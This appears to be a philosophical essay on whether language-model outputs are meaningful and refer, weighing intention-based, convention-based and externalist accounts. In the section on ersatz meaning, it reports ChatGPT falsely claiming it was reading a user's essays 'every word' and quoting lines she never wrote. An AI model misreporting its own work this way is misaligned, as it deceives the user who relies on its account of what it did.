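There are six ways to pair the three English words with the three German ones, but only one of them preserves all the distances. It pairs "dog" with "Hund", "cat" with "Katze" and "car" with "Auto", so we can find the translations without knowing any German. Real vectors represent thousands of words and their distances match only roughly, but researchers have still extracted bilingual dictionaries this way.

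Søgaard reasons that this would be impossible if language models had learned only grammar and the inferential relations among words, so they must have learned something more. But inferential relations might be enough. "Dog" is related to "animal" in much the same way as "Hund" is to "Tier", so two networks of inferences could match even if neither had any connection with dogs. They most likely match because English and German speakers live among the same things and talk about them in similar ways. That supports the claim that models carry information about the world, but it doesn't show that any of their internal states has the function of carrying it.

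Researchers have also matched the vectors of language models with those of systems that process images. This comes closer to reference because real things, such as dogs, leave traces in photographs. But the language model itself may not use the match when researchers are the ones who make it. Søgaard calls this kind of link weak reference, because it connects words with another representation of the world, and distinguishes it from strong reference to the world itself.

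In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 made such a link itself. They gave it the names of some shades of red with the numbers that computers use to encode them, and it could then match names for shades of blue to their codes. It had learned the relations among colour words well enough to infer the other matches from a few examples. The codes are still text, but they follow a standard that doesn't depend on which words people tend to use together.

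### Five conditions and one verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein take a condition from each of several theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them.

| Condition | Some of the evidence they give |
|---|---|
| The system's states carry information about the world | Probes recover the position on the board from Othello-GPT's activations |
| The states affect what the system does | Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhymes before it writes the line that leads to them |
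| The system reasons with them in familiar ways | GPT-4 judges whether an object is a mop from its design, structure and use, much as people do |
| Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent | GPT-3, given examples of north and east in a grid of numbers, can identify south and west |
| They result from a process of selection | Training adjusts a model to improve its performance |

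Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

The case for representation is strong if each theory needs only its own condition to be met. But the evidence comes from several models, and Coelho Mollo and Millière require a single state both to carry information and to have the function of carrying it. Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting both requirements, but the world it represents is a board game. Even there, Goldstein and Levinstein note that some of its success comes from rules of thumb. Nobody has yet shown as much for a feature like the one for Paris, though the evidence about maps suggests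 researchers could.

None of the five conditions mentions life, and either learning or survival can satisfy the one about selection. Someone who accepts premise 2 of the stakes argument can still reject these theories. They could hold, for example, that representation depends on conscious experience, a view Goldstein and Levinstein set aside because it is hard to tell whether an AI system has any. But the objection would then be that the model lacks consciousness, and it is unclear what the stakes would add to it.

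## Whether a sentence needs a speaker who intends its meaning

Even if a language model's states have no content of their own, the stakes argument needs premise 5 to conclude that the model's output is meaningless. Premise 5 is that an output is meaningful only if its producer has states with content. The usual defence of this premise is that words are only marks or sounds, and that only a speaker's intention can make them mean one thing instead of another.

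### What a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of such intentions in *Meaning* (1957), which begins by separating two uses of the word "mean". If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. The second use, which Grice calls nonnatural, allows for such mistakes, and he explains it by what people intend.

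Grice says that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise this intention. He imagines showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would become suspicious even if he found the photograph by accident, so it hardly matters whether he realises that someone wanted him to see it. A drawing of the same scene will convince him only if he realises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something and isn't just doodling. Grice thinks only the person with the drawing means something by it, even though both people intend to make Mr X believe something.

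The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly for that reason.

A language model may well fail this demanding condition, but it is a condition on speaker meaning, and premise 5 also has to cover sentence meaning. As a first attempt, Grice suggested that what a sentence means in general depends on what people intend to achieve by using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work also relied on other semantic notions, so he did not reduce sentence meaning entirely to intentions, contrary to a common belief. Even his first suggestion is about people in general, so "This mushroom is safe to eat" could get its meaning from what English speakers usually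 intend by it, and keep that meaning when nobody intends anything.

Grice noticed a similar case. When a traffic light turns red, this means that traffic must stop, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town council, meant this by the change. He still thought that the meaning somehow involved somebody's intentions. So one can accept his account and reject premise 5, unless there is a reason to think that every use of a sentence needs its own intention.

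### Marks on a beach

The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued for this stronger claim in 1982. *Against Theory, now with bots!* retells their example. Someone walking on a beach finds marks in the sand that look like the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below it. The walker must either suppose that an agent, such as Wordsworth's ghost, is writing the poem or treat the marks as an accident of erosion. Knapp and Michaels argue that accidental marks only resemble words. They thought the same choice applied to computers. In their view, no language is without intention, so the only real issue was whether computers could have intentions.

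The critic Toril Moi objects that we immediately recognise the marks as words and doesn't see how we could go back to seeing them as mere marks. *Against Theory, now with bots!* replies that anyone who reads them as a poem is already treating them as intentional. Readers may do this, but they can assume an intention that isn't there. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover avoid the problem by locating meaning in the receiver's experience. They use a version of the example with a peace symbol to argue that American free-speech law should protect the output of computers. But if the receiver's experience is enough, it is hard to see how anyone could misread anything.

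The wave example is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because the waves have neither intentions nor any connection with English. They would have left the same marks if nobody had ever spoken it. Green's dust, which settles by chance into the shape of a sentence, also lacks both. We may be right to deny that the marks are words, but we can't tell from the example whether the reason is the missing intentions or the missing connection with English. Even if a language model has no intentions, it does have that connection, because its output depends at every step on what it learned from people's writing.

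### The octopus's replies

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. In their thought experiment, an octopus answers telegraph messages after learning only which signals follow which, so it has access to the expressions but not the intents. When an islander sends it instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because the other islander used to say this in similar exchanges, and she is satisfied. But when an angry bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about and can't help.

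Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a message about the bear, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better, so bad advice is no longer a reliable sign that a system learned only from text. The reply about the catapult is more important. It succeeded, but Bender and Koller say that the islander did all the work of making sense of it.

But they also recognise sentence meaning, which they call conventional meaning. The islander can make sense of "Cool idea, great job!" because she knows what it means in English, and that meaning doesn't depend on who sends it. The story therefore supports the claim that the octopus, like Green with his Swahili sentence, doesn't understand its own messages.

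Bender and Koller's treatment of Java programs makes intention look even less necessary. They define a program's meaning as the function it computes, which maps each input to an output. The meaning of a program with a bug is therefore the function it actually computes, even if the programmer intended a different one. By this definition, code that a model generates has a meaning whether or not the model intended one. Bender and Koller could reply that Java is a special case, because its designers made it unambiguous and largely independent of context. The most thorough defence of premise 5 starts from the fact that English is neither.

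### Bats and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless because a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what her words literally say, and models lack the necessary intentions. Their conclusion concerns what a sentence means on a particular occasion, so it goes well beyond denying that a model means anything by its outputs.

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The words for the animal and the cricket bat look and sound the same by coincidence. Sita believes an animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even when another interpretation fits the situation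 better.

Pronouns and comparisons raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" most naturally refers to Maya, but it could easily refer to Sita if we know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model outputs one of these sentences with no relevant intention, there is no fact about which of these meanings the sentence has.

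By themselves, these cases show at most that some of a model's sentences are indeterminate, not meaningless. If there is nothing in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false whether "bat" means the animal or the club, so the sentence can be false even if nothing determines which one it means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer a further argument, meant to cover every sentence. A string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so its shape doesn't give it a meaning. Conventions do, but they are arbitrary and vary between communities. People can communicate only if they arrive at the same interpretation, so something has to determine which conventions apply on each occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the back of a car. On their view, the speaker's intention determines which variety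 of English she is speaking.

They add that she can't intend whatever she likes. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand her. But if the setting can rule out a meaning, perhaps it can also select one. If a driver in Leeds asks a chatbot where her spare tyre is, and it replies, "It's in the boot, under the carpet," her question seems to settle which variety of English is relevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that this tells the driver how to interpret the reply, but doesn't make her interpretation correct. Their case about the bat, however, relied on our judgment that Sita had said something false. If the tyre is actually under the back seat, most people will judge that the chatbot's reply is false too.

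Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their conclusion to every word a model produces, even "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows. From two statements we can infer their conjunction, and from the conjunction we can infer either statement. An electrical component called an AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is high only when both inputs are high, but it doesn't join statements. They argue that "and" expresses conjunction only if it joins things that can be true or false, so a model's "and" is as meaningless as the words around it.

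### Intentions that nobody has to think about

Hardly anyone thinks about conventions while talking, and small children couldn't state any. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions. For example, a speaker named Sita connects the word "bat" with two concepts, one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say a sentence with "bat" in it, she implicitly intends to talk about an animal.

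This makes the requirement much easier to meet, but they argue that language models still fail it. One reason they give is that models process tokens, many of which are not units of meaning. A program chooses the tokens mainly by how often sequences of characters occur, so a set based on English might include "ee" but not "aa". In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić point out that human listeners have a similar problem. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a listener has to work out where the words begin and end. Starting with the wrong units doesn't prevent a system from finding the right ones later.

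Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model can't tell whether its numbers encode a language or the brain activity of a fish. That is true of an untrained network, but training on English gives a network weights that would be of little use for proteins. They commit the redescription fallacy when they argue that, because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, a model's beliefs and intentions, if it has any, concern only tokens.

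Their comparison with a person answering a question is more persuasive. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to a station near the university, and because she wants to answer sincerely, she says so. She might word this in several ways, but each would express the same belief. A model assigns probabilities to tokens and selects one partly at random, so it can give incompatible answers if asked the same question twice.

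This difference is real when a model has no settled answer. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays and the program picks one at random, no earlier state of the model favoured that date. But if nearly all the probability goes to continuations that name the F train, chance affects little more than the wording, as it might with Sita.

### Whether "bat" always has the same vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If that were so, the vector could not determine which of the two the word meant.

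The claim is true of the first step, in which the model looks up a fixed vector for each token. In later layers, attention heads add information from the surrounding text. Leaving out much of the detail, the new vector for a token is

*h*′ = *h* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *h* is its old vector, each *v* is information from a token in the text, and each *a* is a weight for how much that information counts. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, one for animals and one for sport, and that "bat" started as (1, 1). If the word "cave" came earlier and had a weight of 0.5, it might add 0.5 × (2, 0), which would make the vector for "bat" (2, 1). If "baseball" came earlier, it might add 0.5 × (0, 2), which would make it (1, 2). Real vectors have thousands of numbers, few of them so easy to interpret, but they vary with context in the same way.

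Stone and Stojnić describe how training could teach a model to distinguish the two meanings of "racket". At first, the vectors for different occurrences of the word vary at random. Training pushes some of them in a direction that helps the model predict words like "tennis" and "serve", and others in a direction that helps it predict "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite two studies, by Coenen and colleagues in 2019 and by Garí Soler and Apidianaki in 2021, as strong evidence that language models represent fine-grained word senses. Both studies examined BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. A chatbot's vector for a word can reflect only the text that came before it, so the studies are less direct evidence about chatbots.

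This shows that a fixed input vector doesn't prevent a model from distinguishing the two kinds of bat. It doesn't yet show that a model implicitly intends to talk about one of them. An intention has to come before the word, but a model computes a vector for "bat" only once "bat" is in the text. The relevant state is therefore the one from which the model predicted the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhymes before it writes a line, which suggests that models can have states of this kind. Researchers could test whether the state just before "bat" differs between the two senses, and whether changing it alters what the model writes next.

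A harder problem is that a vector might distinguish "bat" near "cave" from "bat" near "baseball" without being about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, however much the vectors vary. To answer them, we need a theory of what makes a state about one thing and not another. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that training can give a state the function of carrying information about the world, a model could have a state about flying mammals. If that state led the model to output "bat", the model would nearly meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard for an implicit intention.

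### How a meaningless answer could inform

People learn a lot from chatbots' answers, which may seem strange if the answers are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the answers to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand, which happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." Someone who sees the trail may find herself reading it as a sentence even if she knows that an ant made it. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning.

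Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. The user takes it to mean the animal because the reply is relevant only on that reading, and because she is more likely to learn something from it. She may gain knowledge this way, but not by being told anything. They think users should generally choose the interpretation they can expect to learn the most from.

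This explains helpful answers quite well, but false ones are harder to explain. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić report that it praised essays whose text it had never retrieved. When she became suspicious, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines that she hadn't written. To call the reply false, or the quotations fabricated, we have to assume the output is about her essays. Stone and Stojnić conclude that such criticism presupposes that the output means something.

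The presupposition doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since they describe models' invented facts as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. One can pretend that a sentence is ordinary English and find that, read that way, it is false. But the pretence has to follow strict rules. Guinzburg couldn't reasonably have taken "reading" to mean something that ChatGPT really had done, even if that would have made the reply true. If users must pretend that the output has exactly the meaning that English gives it, the conventions of English determine nearly everything about how they interpret it, and it is hard to see why the resulting meaning is ersatz.

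### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: that chatbots' output is meaningful, that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and regard ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for both people and chatbots.

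What words mean can differ from what the speaker intended. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false and she loses the point, although everyone knows what she meant. A doctor may accidentally send a nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she was following instructions. These cases don't quite show that words can have a meaning with no intention behind them, since the contestant did intend to speak English and answer the question.

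Stone and Stojnić therefore give their own account of what makes a sound or mark a word. In psychologists' models of speech, the concept a speaker wants to express activates several related words in memory, and she says the most active one. Sometimes this is the wrong word, and she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". For Stone and Stojnić, she has still used the word "bat", whatever she intended. Which word it is depends on its history, going back to when someone coined it. So "racket" in the sporting sense, which comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, is a different word from "racket" meaning a noise, which began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

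On this account, the waves on the beach produce no words because they select nothing from a vocabulary. The account also explains why Sita's sentence about the bat is false, since her mind selected the word for the animal. Such selection is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention, which is also an internal state that leads to a word. The two accounts differ when the mind selects the wrong word. Stone and Stojnić's seems better in that case, because "rats" didn't mean cats. The accounts also differ on whether the internal state must involve a concept with content. Stone and Stojnić think a model's items need only the right causal connection with words in its training text.

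They argue that conventions also determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. On their view, listeners do more than work out whom the speaker has in mind. People find something wrong with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", although the speaker obviously means Thatcher. They hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, because the comparison links it to the name in the same grammatical position.

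This is good evidence that conventions limit what a pronoun can refer to, whatever the speaker wants. But the convention doesn't determine whether the sentence about Liz reports a reaction or makes a comparison. The surrounding text will often settle that. If it doesn't, a model's sentence may stay ambiguous on Stone and Stojnić's account, but the account gives no reason to call it meaningless.

On one view, a system's output can have meaning even if the system doesn't understand it, intend anything by it or have a mind. Proponents compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. Similarly, they argue, ChatGPT's "I am actually reading them" can be a false English sentence even if ChatGPT didn't assert it.

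### What would connect intention with survival

None of this depends on whether the speaker can die. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have intentions concern tokens, training and chance, and would apply equally to a model that ceased to exist whenever it made a mistake. Stone and Stojnić imagine a chatbot whose replies come from an evil demon with a human-like mind and supernatural speed. On the intention view, the demon's communicative intentions make its replies meaningful, whether or not it is mortal.

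A defender of the stakes argument could argue that intending requires wanting, and that only a living thing can want anything. Grice's speaker does want to affect her audience, but not necessarily for the sake of her own survival. The forager in despair may still want her companion to eat something safe. So this argument supports the claim that a speaker must care about something, but the defender would have to show separately that caring depends on being alive.

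Premise 2 would link intentions to stakes more directly. To intend to say that a mushroom is safe, a speaker must be able to represent mushrooms. If representing anything requires stakes, so does intending to say anything. But the claim about intentions then supports the claim about stakes only with the help of premise 2, so it gives no independent support. If selected functions are the only stakes that content requires, the link also leaves open whether a model could acquire intentions through training.

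## Whether model outputs inherit meaning from human speakers

Even if the conventions of English can give a sentence a meaning that nobody intends, something still has to connect its words to particular people and things. According to semantic externalism, part of that connection lies outside the speaker's head, in the history of the words. A language model learns its words from people, so the words in its output might refer to things because those people's words did.

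### Referring to someone you know nothing about

The philosopher Saul Kripke objected to an older view, which he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. He argued that many people who have heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him even though they couldn't say how he differs from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. Feynman's parents gave him the name, other people picked it up, and a chain of speakers now leads from any user of the name back to him.

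Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use a similar case in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Luke, who is taking a logic class, has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article is wrong, because Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved it. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel and the text would be true. But the text is false, so "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though Luke knows nothing of substance about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not refer to Peano, because no chain of uses connects their trail to him.

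Suppose a language model learns from the same article and generates the same false sentence. One might object that its words don't refer because the model, like the octopus, has only encountered strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories, which can determine what the words refer to even if the user doesn't know those histories. The model has never met Peano and may believe nothing true about him, but the same is true of Luke. In their view, what matters is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They think its ordinary-looking conversation suggests that it does, but not decisively.

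Communities also matter because speakers rely on experts. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says, "This is a beech." Her statement is false because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that he can also refer to Peano. So isolation need not prevent reference. But Izzy is alive and badly wants to get out, so a defender of the stakes argument can also accept that he refers to Peano.

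A word's causal history may not be enough to determine what the word refers to. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample that people have called "water" also contained oxygen, so both belong to the word's history. Appealing to chemists doesn't help much, because what they count as water varies with the experiment. Something else, perhaps what speakers had in mind, has to determine which of the two the word refers to. But this problem concerns how "water" first came to refer to water, and once people have solved it, later users need not solve it again. The example suggests that minds must play some part in a word's history, but not that they must play a part in every use.

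### An aardvark named Napoleon

Kripke required more than a causal chain. He thought that anyone who learns a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person she learned it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor when she calls the animal, although she learned the name from people who used it for him. Ostertag concludes that intentions link the chain together, and doubts that models have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that deference to a community can replace a speaker's intentions.

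One reply is that the intention needed can be very slight. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to use a word as others do may be enough. They leave open whether models have even that intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than small children, who can refer to people by name.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no intentions but argues that the names they produce still refer. Kripke requires speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. This excludes cases like giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, where the name no longer refers to the emperor. People need this intention because they are free to use an old name in a new way. Models are not, because their developers built them to use words as people use them in the training text. Koch thinks this design keeps a model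 to the old use of a name, as the intention does for people.

Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial, partly because models learn words by building vectors, which isn't how people seem to learn them. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim is about what developers build models to do, not how models do it. Koch also thinks that people need the intention only when they first learn a name, and that later uses keep the reference as long as the speaker has no contrary intention.

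A model can also take up a new use of a name. Suppose a user writes, "My aardvark is called Napoleon. What should I feed Napoleon?" If the model answers that Napoleon needs ants and termites, the answer is about the aardvark. Koch's account allows for this because a model can pick up a name from a chat message as well as from its training text. The chain that the name belongs to seems to depend on which earlier uses led the model to produce it, and we can test this by changing the message. If the user had named her aardvark Nelson, the answer would have been about Nelson.

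Kripke's example shows that an intention can break a chain, but not that continuing one requires an intention. An intention to preserve reference can also fail. Grindrod notes that the philosopher Gareth Evans used the name "Madagascar" to criticise Kripke's requirement. The name once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. He and the people who learned the name from him meant to use it as others did, yet it now refers to the island.

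*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's attacks on description theories. Pepp's talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* adds the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist semantics, in which words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and consumerist semantics, in which they get it from the language, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp argues that human language has meaning in both ways and a model's output only in the second, and that this difference is real but doesn't make the output's meaning an illusion. On this view, a model's "Peano" refers only to what the language makes it refer to, whereas a person can also use a word to refer to something else, as the neighbour did when he called a wolfhound a deerhound.

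Baggio and Murphy object that externalism explains only a narrow class of words, which excludes "I" and "here". These words have no fixed referent to pass along a chain of speakers. At most, a model could inherit the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Under that rule, the "I" in ChatGPT's reply to Amanda Guinzburg, "I am actually reading them", might refer to the model, the whole program or nothing at all.

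### What it takes to use a public word

Grindrod asks what it takes to use a word that already has a meaning. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, but following a convention may require less than creating one. Grindrod applies two theories of language, Evans's and Millikan's, to language models.

On Evans's theory, each name has a naming practice, which includes the information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add information from their own dealings with it, while consumers only draw on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it in the full sense. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because several people may share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the conversation,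 including what comes after the name, could determine whose name it is.

Grindrod argues that models are consumers because they store the information that goes with a name and can rephrase it or expand on it. Without special training, even early models such as GPT-2 showed some ability to tell whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organisation. On this account, models, unlike people, are never producers, so they depend on people who deal with things directly. This is a fair description of a model that receives only text, but a model with a camera that could recognise a particular church and report that its roof had collapsed would come close to being a producer. Evans's distinction does not require a producer to have anything at stake.

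Millikan's theory requires even less of the user. People keep copying a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and Millikan calls this useful effect its stabilizing function. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because it descends from earlier ones, even if nobody believes it. Unlike the ants' trail, a model's output descends from earlier sentences, and Grindrod argues that training makes the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use each word. A program that used only the previous word would miss most of these factors. Grindrod concedes that a word's function explains a model's use of it in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past usage.

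In this theory, the stakes that help give a phrase its meaning belong to people. If foragers had regularly fallen ill after eating mushrooms described as "safe to eat", they would have stopped relying on the phrase, and it would have died out or changed its meaning. It means what it does partly because it was useful to people who had to decide what to eat. A model can use the phrase without having to make that decision itself.

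### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page from a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference because it depends on what an author wrote.

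But a model, unlike a photocopier, generates new sentences. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. The second program takes a real sentence and replaces the names in it, which might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

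They suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A grammatical string can still be unintelligible, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Models that learn from intelligible text nearly always generate intelligible text, but would generate gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. Their sentences can therefore inherit meaning as wholes, not just word by word. The account doesn't require the sentences to be true, so even a model entirely indifferent to truth could produce meaningful ones.

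New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", a critical figure in the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did invent it, nobody in the training text had used it for him. In their second example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts. No earlier use of those names could have referred to the parts, because the parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

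Perhaps somebody else's intentions give the new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

| Whose intentions | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rate replies during fine-tuning | Models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text |
| The model's creators | Two teams might build the same model, one for chatting and one only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's output had meaning |
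| The user who writes the prompt | A program might generate the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, people could learn from it, but it still wouldn't be a word |

They consider the reader's intentions the most promising of these. But the names would be easy to explain if models themselves had intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that an interpretationist could already attribute such states to language models, which need not be conscious or intelligent to have them.

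A less ambitious explanation is that the text itself introduces the name. Kripke allowed that we can name whatever fits a description, and Koch thinks that models could in principle introduce names this way. If a model names "the tower on the left" of its picture, the description picks out the tower because its words already have meanings. This explanation works less well for Marion Starlight, because much of her description also fits Saint-Just, who served on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something besides the description has to explain why, such as an intention or a state inside the model that is about him.

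### Designers and referential profiles

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's names can refer, but denies that they belong to Kripke's chains. Wheeler says that training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to using his philosophy books to count how often "and" occurs, where what the books say would be irrelevant. The comparison leaves out much of what a model learns, since what it generates after the name "Peano" depends heavily on what people have written about Peano.

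Wheeler thinks that a language model's words refer to things because its developers designed it to give true and relevant answers. He imagines that he and his son, who are both called Samuel, share an email account. When a bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel", the name refers to whichever of them gave the bank his details, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature because its makers designed it to.

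Wheeler also argues that an accidental duplicate of a language model, like Swampman, would not produce truths. But as with the marks on the beach, the reason could be that the duplicate has no connection with English. Lederman and Mahowald's example of the two teams is a better test, because the model that measures probabilities has the same connection with English as the chatbot, although its makers never meant it to tell anyone anything. If it generated the sentence about Peano and incompleteness, the sentence would seem just as false. This suggests that the history of the words matters more than the designers' intentions.

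Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist account but thinks it makes reference look too much like a hook between one word and one thing. Since we can't inspect other people's thoughts, we judge whether people are referring to Paris by how they use the word, such as whether they distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls the descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and practices of correction behind such use a referential profile. People's profiles leave traces in what they write, and training turns these traces into numerical relations inside a model. If the model's outputs refer as a result, Rhee calls that reference derivative because it comes from how people deal with the world.

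Luke has almost no profile for Peano and still refers to him, so individual users of a name don't seem to need one. Profiles may be more useful for explaining how a person or a model settles on one of several possible referents. Researchers could check whether a model's activations when it writes about Marion Starlight resemble those for Robespierre more than those for Saint-Just. If they do, that would be some evidence that the name refers to Robespierre.

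### After the last speaker has died

If models' outputs inherit their meaning in any of these ways, premise 5 is false and the stakes argument doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. But a defender of the argument can reply that words have meaning only because living people, to whom truth mattered, once used them. On this version, a model's sentences are meaningful, but they could not have been if such people had never existed.

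Suppose an epidemic kills everyone while a solar-powered computer keeps printing text from a language model. On Monday it prints that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and on Tuesday, after the last English speaker has died, it prints the same sentence again. It would be strange if Monday's sentence were false and Tuesday's were meaningless. A chain of uses still leads back to Peano, and Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier needed no supervision. The name "Aristotle" has had no living producers for more than two thousand years. On Millikan's theory, a sentence can have the function of informing hearers even if no hearers are left. A theory on which meaning depends on readers would have to count possible readers, but the other theories require only that there were living speakers in the past.

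It is less clear whether outputs inherit meaning when they are about something new. If the computer controls a telescope and names a star that explodes after everyone has died, no human has ever referred to that explosion. The name may still refer to it through a description in inherited words, such as "the explosion at these coordinates". If a description isn't enough, the model needs a state of its own that is about the explosion. Usage could also change. If the model gradually started to print "beech" where people would have written "elm", with no experts left to defer to, it might be indeterminate whether the model was making a mistake or the word had changed its meaning.

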